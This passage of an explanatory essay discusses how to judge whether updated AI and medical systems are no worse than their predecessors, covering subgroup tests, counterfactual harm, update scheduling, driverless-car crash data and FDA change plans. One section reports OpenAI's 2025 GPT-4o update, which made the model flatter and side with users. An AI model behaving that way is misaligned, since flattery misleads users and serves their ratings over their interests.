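Applying the rule to each group separately takes far more data. The hospital would need about 140 kidney patients on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as 80% to 65% at the 5% significance level. Only one patient in ten has kidney disease, so that means about 1,400 patients on each version. Showing that kidney patients have lost no more than four points would take about 1,600 of them on each version, even if the two versions are equally good for them. That means about 16,000 patients on each version, or 32,000 overall.

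Testing many groups makes it hard for any update to pass. Suppose the hospital tests 20 separate groups, and a new version that is just as good as the old one has an 80% chance of passing each test. Its chance of passing all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The hospital could allow wider margins for small groups, but they would then get the weakest protection.

Small groups also get weaker guarantees when the hospital revises a model continuously. If it runs Feng and colleagues' method separately for each group, the bound on the extra loss is about seven times as loose for a group of 500 patients as for one of 5,000.

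Feng and colleagues also simulated a less demanding option, a single model that takes group membership into account. Compared with a model that ignored the groups, it lowered calibration error from 0.655 to 0.465 in the smaller of two groups, which made up 20% of patients, but raised it slightly in the larger one, from 0.199 to 0.270. Both errors were still much lower than the locked model's (1.371 and 0.612).

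Groups also overlap, and a loss among patients who belong to more than one group can go unnoticed. Suppose the old version succeeds for 80% of every kind of patient, and the table shows the new version's success rates in four groups of equal size.

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 94% | 70% | 82% |
| 65 and over | 70% | 94% | 82% |
| All ages | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Separate tests by age and by sex would show a two-point gain in every group, even though half of the patients have lost ten points. The hospital could test every combination, but ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and most would contain very few patients. Running a separate model for each overlapping group doesn't work either, because an older woman would get one prediction as a woman and another as an older patient. Feng and colleagues studied only two groups, chosen in advance,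 and left open how to protect many groups, or groups that doctors have not yet defined.

### How many people does an improvement make worse off?

Some individuals may be worse off even if every group gains on average. Suppose a new treatment raises the success rate from 50% to 55%. Let x be the percentage of patients who would recover on the old treatment but not on the new one. Together with x, the two success rates determine what percentage would recover only on the new treatment, on both, or on neither.

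| Type of patient | Share (%) | If x is 0 | If x is 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers on either treatment | 50 − x | 50 | 5 |
| Recovers only on the old one | x | 0 | 45 |
| Recovers only on the new one | 5 + x | 5 | 50 |
| Recovers on neither | 45 − x | 45 | 0 |

The top two rows must add up to 50, because those are the patients who recover on the old treatment. The first and third rows must add up to 55, and all four to 100. No share can be negative, so x can be anything from 0 to 45. The last two columns describe a treatment that harms nobody and one that harms almost half of all patients, but a trial would give the same results for both. A larger trial would measure the 50% and the 55% more precisely but would not show where x falls in that range, since nobody can observe the same patient on both treatments.

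*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that limits of this kind are the tightest that outcome data allow. The share made worse off is at least as large as any fall in the success rate, and at most the smaller of the old success rate and the new failure rate. For the hospital's improvement from 80% to 84%, the range is 0 to 16%.

Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range. Once the hospital knows that success fell by 15 points among kidney patients, it can conclude that at least 15% of them, or 1.5% of all patients, are worse off. Characteristics that predict who will recover can lower the upper limit. Suppose the overall rise from 50% to 55% is the average of a rise from 90% to 95% in the healthier half of patients and from 10% to 15% in the sicker half. At most 5% of the healthier half can be worse off, because only 5% fail on the new treatment, and at most 10% of the sicker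 half can be, because only 10% recovered on the old one. The overall limit drops from 45% to 7.5%.

Kallus applied the method to a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, public job counseling or private job counseling. A slightly larger share found work within six months with public counseling than with private. Judging by the outcomes alone, switching people from private to public counseling might have hurt nobody. But when Kallus included information about the participants, the lower limit on the share of people harmed rose above zero, even allowing for sampling error. Some people would therefore lose from the switch, though the data don't show who they are. Kallus suggests starting with the kinds of people for whom the average effect looks negative.

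### Does harm count for more than an equal benefit?

Suppose half of the patients with a disease die without treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so 80% also survive. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use this example to argue that equal survival rates can hide an important difference in harm. Half of the people the second drug kills would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of patients, while the first drug harms none.

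Richens and colleagues define harm and benefit by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, which serves as the baseline. Harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, and benefit is the amount by which they would have been worse off. A system that optimizes only average outcomes will accept any harm that comes with a slightly larger benefit. Richens and colleagues instead subtract an extra penalty for harm, so a benefit has to be several times larger than the harm to outweigh it.

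In a model of how the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole reduces symptoms, with no drug as the default, lowering the dose from the one that worked best on average cut expected harm by 90% and average benefit by only 2%. These figures depend on assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which cannot be fully checked against trial data.

A related method protects the judgment of human experts. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that narrow the options an expert chooses from. Such a system does harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with its help. Under certain assumptions, researchers can determine from data how often this happens, or at least estimate a range, and the method keeps the average below a limit the user chooses.

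*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) studies how to choose treatments when harming one patient counts for more than failing to save another. Suppose the hospital counts each harm as two missed benefits. In the example where success rises from 50% to 55%, if x patients in 100 lose from the switch, then 5 + x gain, so the net value of switching is (5 + x) − 2x, or 5 − x. Switching is worthwhile only if x is below 5, but the data are consistent with any value up to 45.

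To get around this, Ben-Michael and colleagues pick the policy whose worst possible loss is smallest compared with a stated baseline. If the baseline is the old treatment, the hospital should keep it, because switching could lose up to 40 points. If the baseline is the new treatment, the hospital should switch, because staying could lose 5. So when the data cannot settle which treatment is better, the recommendation depends on the choice of baseline. They found the same thing in records of right heart catheterization, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart to help with diagnosis. Their advice on which patients should have the procedure varied substantially with the baseline and the weight given to harm.

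Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, raise two main objections to this approach. The first is that more people will generally die. Suppose a treatment saves 20 patients in 100 and kills 10 who would have lived. A rule that gives each death caused by treatment three times the weight of a life saved will withhold the treatment, and ten more patients in every 100 will die. The second is that nobody can check the result, because we can almost never know whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it. A regulator therefore could not audit a promise to keep such deaths below a limit.

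They describe an alternative definition but endorse neither. Under the alternative, a doctor harms a patient by choosing a treatment with worse expected results for patients with the same known characteristics. Giving the new version to kidney patients would count as harm, but the switch from 50% to 55% would not, however many individuals did worse, unless the hospital could tell who they were. This is close to medical practice, since a doctor who uses one of two equally successful treatments has met the standard of care even if a particular patient would have done better on the other.

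A hospital can test a promise of this second kind in a trial, so it is the more useful kind for a baseline rule. But Richens and colleagues' distinction still matters when there is other evidence about causes. If an autopsy shows that a drug destroyed a patient's liver, doctors know that the drug harmed that patient, which they could not learn from the survival rate alone.

### When the score rises and the product gets worse

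A guarantee also covers only what the company measures, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update made GPT-4o more flattering to users. The update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial alone, so comparing them with the baseline one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

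Before release, the company ran tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests focused mostly on malicious users, and an A/B test on a small group. The A/B test measured ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and product use, and its results were good. It could show that people liked the model, but not whether agreeing with them was good for them. For example, someone who is angry at a relative may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes their side.

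The expert testers who felt something was slightly off did not name flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about tone. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of an impression. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call."

The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's shorter account, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of the product changes over time.

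OpenAI then said it would add tests for flattery and let behavioral problems block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results were good. That makes the rule less precise, since testers may disagree, but the company had just approved a model it did not want by following a precise rule about ratings.

### Rare, severe harm

A limit on how often updates do harm does not limit how much harm each one can do. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, plan in advance when to replace a policy with a retrained one. They call an update unsafe if it lowers average performance in the target population, and they cap the expected number of unsafe updates. An update that lowers the hospital's average by a tenth of a point counts the same as one that lowers it by 30 points. The update that hurt the kidney patients would count as safe,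 since it raised the average.

Limits on average loss do take the size of a harm into account, but only as far as the score reflects it. Suppose the version that raises success from 80% to 84% also causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 1,000. Among 10,000 patients, it brings 400 more recoveries and ten deaths. If the hospital records only whether each patient recovered, a death counts the same as a patient who stays ill for another month, and the update passes easily. If a death counted as much as 100 ordinary failures, the update would be clearly worse than the baseline. Someone has to choose that weight, because no statistical method can determine it.

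The hospital could instead limit the average loss among the worst-affected tenth of patients. Kallus shows that with yes-or-no outcomes, this figure depends only on the average effect and the share of patients made worse off, so it adds no information about severity. It could add such information if the hospital graded outcomes from full recovery to death. But the worst-affected tenth of 10,000 patients is 1,000 people, and ten deaths among them might not change the average much.

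At the scale of commercial AI, even rare harms can affect many people. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. If a model's encouragement led one in a million of them to do something dangerous each week, 500 people would do so every week, and an A/B test on a small share of users would probably miss it. Restricting in advance what a system may do, as the Oralytics trial did, protects against such harms more reliably than measuring the system's average performance.

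### Are people entitled to the baseline?

The rule treats falling below the baseline as worse than missing an equal improvement. One possible justification is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews the long history of this claim. In 1975 James Rachels argued against it with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die.

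Warren Quinn replied that the distinction between killing and letting die concerns what can justify an act, not how much blame the person deserves. The two can be equally bad when unjustified, even if killing needs a much stronger justification. His deeper argument is that if doctors could injure someone whenever others stood to gain more, that person would have no real say over their own body. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this shows only that people need some protected rights, not why the right not to be harmed should take priority.

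Even if Quinn is right, replacing a treatment with a worse one may not count as causing harm. It clearly does if the new drug poisons patients, but if the drug simply fails to work, the hospital has withdrawn help, and philosophers disagree about whether that is causing harm. Many people think a doctor who takes one patient off a respirator to save five others is letting that patient die. But an enemy who pulls away a safety net that a firefighter has placed under a falling person seems to be killing that person.

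Jeff McMahan's explanation is that it matters who provided the protection, whether it needs further effort to continue, and whether it is already working. By those tests, a hospital that retires its own system for future patients is more like the doctor, and a patient halfway through a successful course of treatment has a stronger complaint than those future patients do. The baseline rule counts every lost recovery equally.

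A hospital that keeps the old version is still acting on its patients. Suppose someone has poisoned a teapot that another person will drink from this afternoon, and now has time either to warn that person or to save five strangers from drowning. Nathan Hanna argues that the poisoner has to give the warning, because the death would be their own doing. If the hospital's current version is injuring some patients, the hospital is in a similar position. Its duty to replace that version is stronger than a general duty to improve care, and it has a stronger case for accepting some risk in the replacement. The heart-rhythm drugs of the 1980s are the extreme case, since nobody is entitled to keep receiving a treatment that kills them.

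The wording of a choice can also change what people see as a loss. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, a disease was expected to kill 600 people, and respondents chose between a safer plan and a gamble with the same average result. 72% chose the safer plan when it was described as saving 200 people, but 22% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. An update that lowers an AI system's success rate from 88% to 86% is a loss compared with last month's version but a gain compared with doctors working without AI. Frances Kamm answers that the correct baseline for judging harm is what would happen if the agent did not intervene. But for a company whose system is already in use, not intervening could mean either leaving the system running or never having installed it.

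A ban on making any individual worse off would rule out almost every change. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue more generally that nearly everything people do will cause some unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so if causing harm is especially hard to justify, everyone should do as little as possible. They say this follows even if the same acts cause as many unforeseeable benefits, because doing good carries no special moral weight to balance the special weight of doing harm (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*).

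Fair treatment under uncertainty is a more workable standard. When the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time instead of 50%, and nobody can tell in advance who will lose, every patient has a reason to want the switch. Those who turn out worse off have had bad luck, but the hospital has not sacrificed them for anyone else. Once the hospital knows that the kidney patients' chances have fallen from 80% to 65%, however, keeping them on the new version would sacrifice them for other patients, and needlessly, since the old version still works for them.

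This argument supports a baseline for every group that the hospital can recognize, but not for each individual. It also requires the hospital to look for such groups, because otherwise the hospital could keep its promise by not collecting the data. The argument weakens over a series of updates if the losses keep falling on the same people. A patient might reasonably accept one gamble with good odds, but if older women lose a little in each of ten updates while everyone else gains, the gamble was not fair to them, even if no single test had enough data to show their loss.

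## How much improvement does caution delay or prevent?

A test that protects patients from a worse version of the system also delays a better version for many of them. The length of the test depends mainly on how small a loss the hospital wants to rule out.

### What a smaller margin costs

Suppose the old and new versions both succeed in 80% of cases and each treats n patients. Each observed success rate has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2/n, so the difference between them has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √(0.32/n). To pass a non-inferiority test with margin M at a one-sided 2.5% significance level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors above −M. If the hospital wants an equally good version to pass 90% of the time, it needs another 1.28 standard errors of room. The margin therefore has to equal 3.24 standard errors, which gives:

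n = 3.24² × 0.32 / M²

Ruling out a five-point loss takes about 1,350 patients on each version, and ruling out a one-point loss takes about 33,600. Cutting the margin to a fifth requires 25 times as many patients.

With a margin of zero, the formula divides by zero, so no sample is large enough. A hospital that demanded proof of "never worse" in this literal sense would accept a new version only if the lower confidence bound on the difference were above zero. For a version exactly as good as the old one, that happens by chance 2.5% of the time, whether the hospital tests 100 patients or ten million, so it would reject 39 out of every 40 such versions.

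If the new version is truly better by D, M + D replaces M in the formula, and the variance changes slightly. The table gives the number of patients needed on each version when the old one succeeds in 80% of cases.

| True success rate of new version | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 1 point | Margin of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,350 | 33,600 | No sample is enough |
| 81% | 920 | 8,250 | 33,000 |
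| 84% | 380 | 1,240 | 1,930 |
| 90% | 120 | 220 | 260 |

Suppose the hospital treats 1,000 patients a month and the new version's true success rate is 84%. Each month the hospital doesn't use it, 40 fewer patients recover. A test with a margin of zero would take almost four months, and about 77 fewer patients in the half on the old version would recover than if they had been on the new one. With a five-point margin, the test would take about three weeks, and about 15 fewer would recover.

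The shorter test still gives decent protection against large losses. A version four points worse than the old one would have about a 5% chance of passing. But a version one point worse would have about a 28% chance, and if it passed, there would be ten fewer recoveries a month until someone noticed.

Strict rules block small improvements. To prove a one-point gain, the hospital would need 33,000 patients for each version, or 66,000 in total. That would take five and a half years, by which time neither version would be worth using. If retraining adds about a point each month, the hospital could instead skip three versions and test the fourth, which would need only 1,930 patients for each version.

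Large software companies hardly face this problem when the outcome they measure is common. Cursor's Tab model handles 400 million requests a day, so it takes about 15 seconds to collect the 67,200 cases needed to rule out a one-point loss. A sensible test would run longer, because requests from the same programmer are not independent and weekday users differ from weekend users, but the delay would be days rather than years.

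### Choosing when to update

The method that Zhou and colleagues published in October 2026 is based on skipping versions. A company trains a new candidate in every period but deploys only some candidates, on dates it fixes in advance, as a device maker might in a PCCP. The safety budget, ε, caps the expected number of harmful updates. A budget of 0.01 allows an average of one harmful update per 100 complete schedules.

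The method plans the dates as follows:

1. It takes many past or simulated runs of the learning process and estimates how good each run's candidates were.
2. For each pair of dates, it counts how often the later candidate was worse than the earlier one. That share is the price of switching from one to the other.
3. It also calculates how much value the earlier candidate would produce if it stayed in use until the later date.
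4. An algorithm then finds the schedule that produces the most value among those whose prices add up to no more than the budget.

Suppose the hospital's second monthly model was worse than its first in 30 of 100 past runs, while its sixth was worse than its first in only three. With a budget of 0.05, the hospital can replace the first model with the sixth, but it can't deploy the second in the meantime.

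Waiting makes an update safer in the study's mathematical model because the expected improvement grows in proportion to time, while the random variation grows only with the square root of time. If the expected gain in one period is 0.3 times the random variation, an update after one period has a 38% chance of being harmful. That chance falls to about 7% after 25 periods and about 0.1% after 100.

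Since the risk falls so steeply, a much stricter budget requires only a moderately longer wait. Over a long horizon of T periods, the best interval between updates is roughly:

wait = (2σ²/μ²) × log(T/ε)

Here μ is the expected improvement per period and σ is the size of the random variation. One of the simulations used 512 periods and a budget of 0.35, which makes the logarithm about 7.3. Each tenfold cut in the budget adds 2.3, so the first lengthens the wait by about a third. Halving μ while σ stays the same makes the wait four times as long. How fast the system learns therefore matters much more than how strict the company is. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which still make some difference over realistic horizons.

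In simulations using 400 learning runs with 60 candidates each, Zhou and colleagues compared their schedules with updating at the best regular interval that fit the budget. In the setting with the clearest improvement, about 25 of 59 updates would have been harmful if the system had updated every time. At a budget of 0.01, their schedule kept 82% of the gain from updating every time, compared with 53% for the regular interval, because it placed most updates in the first half of the run, when the system was learning fastest.

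A simpler rule, which also used freely chosen update dates but gave every update the same share of the budget, was never more than six percentage points behind. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from not updating on a regular schedule.

Worthwhile updates required larger budgets in the noisier settings. None fit a budget under 0.03 in the middle setting, or under about 0.2 in the noisiest. A company with a stricter budget would have had to keep its first model.

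The test on real data gave a more extreme result in the same direction. It used 19,285 patients from the International Stroke Trial, which had randomly assigned people to aspirin or no aspirin. Each policy chose who should get aspirin, and success meant being alive and independent six months later. Zhou and colleagues set aside a fifth of the records for evaluation and drew 500 random streams of patients from the rest. In each stream, they trained the first policy on 4,000 records and a new one after every 250 more, for a total of 46 policies per stream.

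Below a budget of 0.432, no schedule with an update did better than keeping the first policy, so the safest worthwhile update had about a 43% chance of making things worse. Updating every time would have produced about 22 or 23 harmful updates out of 45, as expected from tossing a coin. The system had apparently learned nearly everything it was going to learn about aspirin from the first 4,000 patients, so caution prevented almost no improvement.

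These results are estimates with no allowance for error. Zhou and colleagues used the same performance figures to choose the schedules and to score them, which tends to make the chosen ones look better than they are, and the true risk could exceed the budget. They also shuffled the stroke patients, so the test could not show what happens when medical practice or the patients change over time.

The method relies on two further assumptions. The first is that candidates improve on average, which rules out the slow decline that update gates are meant to catch. The second is that the choice of which version to deploy doesn't affect the data used to train the next one. That might hold for a model that reads scans if doctors check every diagnosis independently, but it fails for the hospital's treatment system, which gets results only for the treatments it recommends. Delaying an update to that system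 therefore delays both the update's benefits and the data it would have produced for training later versions.

### A forecast for driverless cars

People have argued for a decade about this kind of waiting with driverless cars. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research organization RAND, uses a model to compare releasing the cars when they are slightly safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. The table gives the main example.

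| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| US lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release example, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, because they learn from the miles they drive. The late release in 2040 would therefore offer cars no safer than the ones people would have had since 2035. It would only remove 20 years of use, and faster adoption would partly offset that loss.

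Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions, and early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because delay can hardly help if a product is better than the alternative from the first day and improves as more people use it. Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve. Users supply those numbers, and the model calculates the results.

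The answer depends mostly on the assumption about learning. If developers could reach the same level of safety through simulation and supervised test driving, waiting for it would take less time and lead to fewer deaths.

Critics attacked the forecast on similar grounds. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety offices, expected driverless cars to reduce crashes significantly but told Medical Xpress (2017) that the analysis was "deeply speculative." He pointed out that there was still no agreed way to measure the cars' safety or compare it with that of human drivers. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes the consumer advocate Harvey Rosenfield calling the promised safety gains "simply speculation." RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a driverless vehicle company and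 said this had no influence on the work.

Both of RAND's policies satisfy the "never worse" rule on average, since even the early cars are 10% safer than human drivers. The model is an argument against demanding near perfection. But RAND's earlier commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised the possibility that even an "at least as good" standard could miss chances to save lives if early use speeds up learning.

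Suppose cars that are 10% more dangerous than human drivers cover 1% of US miles for a year. With about 37,000 road deaths a year, as in 2016, they would cause about 37 extra deaths. Suppose also that the experience gained allows a fleet that is 80% safer than human drivers, covering 10% of miles, to arrive a year earlier. That would save about 3,000 lives. By total deaths, early release is clearly better, but the 37 people would have died for the benefit of others, and the estimate of how much faster the cars would learn is the least certain number in the calculation.

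A fatal crash can also end the learning. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, and warned that a backlash could halt the industry. There is some evidence for that worry. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car operated by Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) says those two crashes were enough to shut down driverless programs.

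### What the crash data show

The best record comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

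Teoh and two other independent road safety researchers have found something similar. Two of the three work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit funded by insurers. Companies had to report even trivial contacts with driverless cars, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers read descriptions of 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. By this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers over about 50 million miles.

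IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks the result down by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, although the sample there was small. Overall, the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

This is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets where they operate. It is much weaker evidence about other companies' cars, because only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a rate, and a company with a poor record has little reason to publish its figures.

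The evidence also does not yet cover deaths or freeways. US roads have about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, so average driving over Waymo's total distance would have led to three or four deaths, too few for a firm comparison. Zipper wrote in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (January 2026) that we do not know. That still seems right for deaths and for the rest of the industry, but it is now hard to defend for injuries in Waymo's main cities.

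People also disagree about the baseline. Waymo compares its cars with all local drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and calls this a comparison with the status quo. In July 2026, Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* presented a report, written with researchers at Hunter College, that used New York's professional for-hire drivers instead. In the report, Waymo's national rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries was 1.5 times the rate for those drivers.

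Comparing robotaxis with professional drivers is reasonable, since those are the drivers they would replace, but the number is very weak. Miller (2026) points out in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that it depends on three crashes. In one of them, a human driving at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo. Allowing for chance alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. Gothamist also reports that the researchers cite discrepancies in the city's data on serious for-hire crashes.

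Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, and this is the total's most important limit as evidence about a system that keeps changing. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that every software update can make past data less predictive. He treats "no worse than human drivers" as one of several conditions, which also include obeying road rules and not shifting risk onto pedestrians or children.

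Crash counts alone could hardly show that a new version is as safe as the last. At Waymo's current crash rates, about 2.5 million miles would normally be enough to show that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Even if two versions were equally safe, ruling out a 50% increase in injury crashes from one to the next, with the same certainty as in the hospital examples, would require about 190 million miles on each. That is more than two-thirds of all the driverless miles Waymo had driven. Waymo instead uses simulations and other tests to assess each release before deployment, and treats the crash record as a later check on that process.

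None of this shows whether the early release RAND modeled would have worked. Waymo cites the model to explain why it does not wait for perfect technology, but it did not launch at the first opportunity either. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Nobody can say whether an earlier launch would have helped the cars learn faster or led to a death that ended the program.

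### When caution is cheap

The harm done by waiting depends first on what people use in the meantime. When Waymo's cars replace human drivers, they avoid about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles. An update that cut the cars' remaining injury crashes by a tenth would avoid about 0.07 more. Keeping the first driverless cars off the road therefore allows more than 40 times as many avoidable injury crashes per mile as holding back such an update. A company can release later versions slowly without doing much harm, and it should, because a mistake will take so long to show up in crash data.

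Delay does more harm when models are improving quickly. If the hospital's models improve by a point a month and each takes three months to approve, patients always get a version three points worse than the newest one, and 30 fewer recover each month. In the simulated update gates, the strictest policies lost the most when retraining reliably helped. Once learning has leveled off, as it seems to have done in the stroke data, the same three-month delay makes almost no difference. The extra regret from conservative exploration also matters less if a bandit system runs long enough.

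Caution is worth more when harm is permanent. If the hospital tries a version with a recovery rate five percentage points lower on 500 patients, about 25 more of them will fail to recover. If those patients can switch to the old treatment and get well a month later, the hospital may reasonably prefer a quick trial to a long wait. But if they die, it needs much better evidence from laboratory work, simulation or past records before it treats the first patient. The same applies to a system that could cause a scandal serious enough to stop all further development.

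Having more users shortens the delay from testing an update but increases the harm a bad one can do. A service with ten million users can test an update on 67,200 of them, less than 1%, and get an answer before the others have lost much by waiting. Releasing a bad version to all ten million would do far more damage than a bad update at any hospital could. A staged release protects against that damage with little delay, though it doesn't protect against rare harms.

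In a small hospital, most of the patients who could have benefited from a test's result may be treated before the test ends. A strict margin then sacrifices much of the possible benefit unless the difference between the treatments is large. The difference was large for ECMO, with death rates of 59% on conventional treatment and 32% with referral to ECMO. A trial with about 70 babies in each group would have had a 90% chance of detecting it. If the death rates had been 34% and 32%, the trial would have needed almost 12,000 in each group.

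## What do regulators and standards require today?

When a regulator reviews every new version, its review adds to the company's own delay. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) studied 168 devices from 2024 and found a median wait of 162 days from submission to authorization. With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA reviews a plan for future changes once, and the maker can then carry them out without asking again.

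### The American change plan

The FDA first described such plans in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress wrote them into law for all medical devices in December 2022, and the FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023. It released the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on December 4, 2024, and reissued it on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The guidance is not legally binding, and a maker can still submit each change separately.

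On February 2, 2026, the FDA replaced most of its own quality-system requirements with an international standard, ISO 13485. Makers must carry out planned changes under their quality systems, so the switch affects their procedures, but the FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar.

A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It also covers how often updates will happen, whether software or people will put them into effect, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
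- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the results that a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination.

Planned changes have to maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness, and they can't alter its intended use. A maker might plan to retrain the model on more data, or to extend its use to images from a new scanner or to a group of patients for whom there was previously too little data.

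In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan is to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set non-inferiority margin of the original version's. If a retrained model passes, the maker can release it. But if the model can also predict instability in advance, the maker needs a new submission before claiming that ability, because the plan contains no method for testing it. The FDA's approach therefore restricts unplanned improvements as well as losses in performance.

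The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This protects against most bio-creep, but a system that has improved a lot could still lose its gains. Suppose the hospital's system has risen from 80% to 90% and the margin is four points. With enough test data, each new version could be one point worse than the last and still pass both comparisons until the success rate approached 76%. Testing against every approved version, as the strictest gates of Feng and colleagues do, would stop the decline at about 86%. In an appendix, the FDA asks how makers will compare performance with "previously validated versions, including the original version," which a reviewer could take to mean all of them.

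The baseline can also move when a company applies to sell a new device. Most devices reach the US market by being shown to be substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan. But once the FDA clears a modified version through a later submission, that version can serve as a predicate too.

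Half of the predicates that Almarie and colleagues identified had been on the market for 2.2 years or less, so a chain could have four or five links in a decade. Only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity, so it is hard to find out whether performance falls along these chains.

The FDA reviews the plan, but the maker runs the tests and keeps the results in its own files. If the maker later submits another change, it has to summarize the earlier ones, but the agency does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally, and the FDA can go to court to stop it.

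When a new version fails its tests, the company is supposed to record the failure and withhold the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is sensible if a data file was corrupted, but it also gives the company another chance to pass by luck, and the company itself investigates the cause.

### Can the software update itself?

In principle, a plan can cover a model that changes without human review. At a January 2025 webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff confirmed that the policy covers continuously learning AI and urged makers to discuss such plans with them before applying. The guidance suggests setting "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates but gives no numbers.

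*Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024) lists what the FDA would probably consider, including how specific the planned changes can be, how the maker will monitor performance over time and across sites, and how users will learn about automatic changes. A plan to return to an earlier version appears in the guidance only as a question for makers to consider.

Specific plans are hard to write for a model that adjusts all its parameters after every patient. Feng and colleagues' method for combining a locked model with a retrained one might fit better. Before the device goes on sale, its maker could name the three coefficients that will change and state a limit on the extra loss. The FDA would still have to decide whether a limit on average loss was enough.

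Japan has had a comparable system since 2020. The regulator first approves a plan, but the maker must then notify the regulator before each planned change. This gives the regulator a chance to notice a problem that an American maker would record only in its own files.

### Why do so few makers have a plan?

Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of the 168 devices, or 17%. Radiology had the most plans, 15, but it also had 125 of the devices, so its rate was 12%, compared with 30% for all other specialties combined. American makers had plans for 24% of their devices and foreign makers for 11%.

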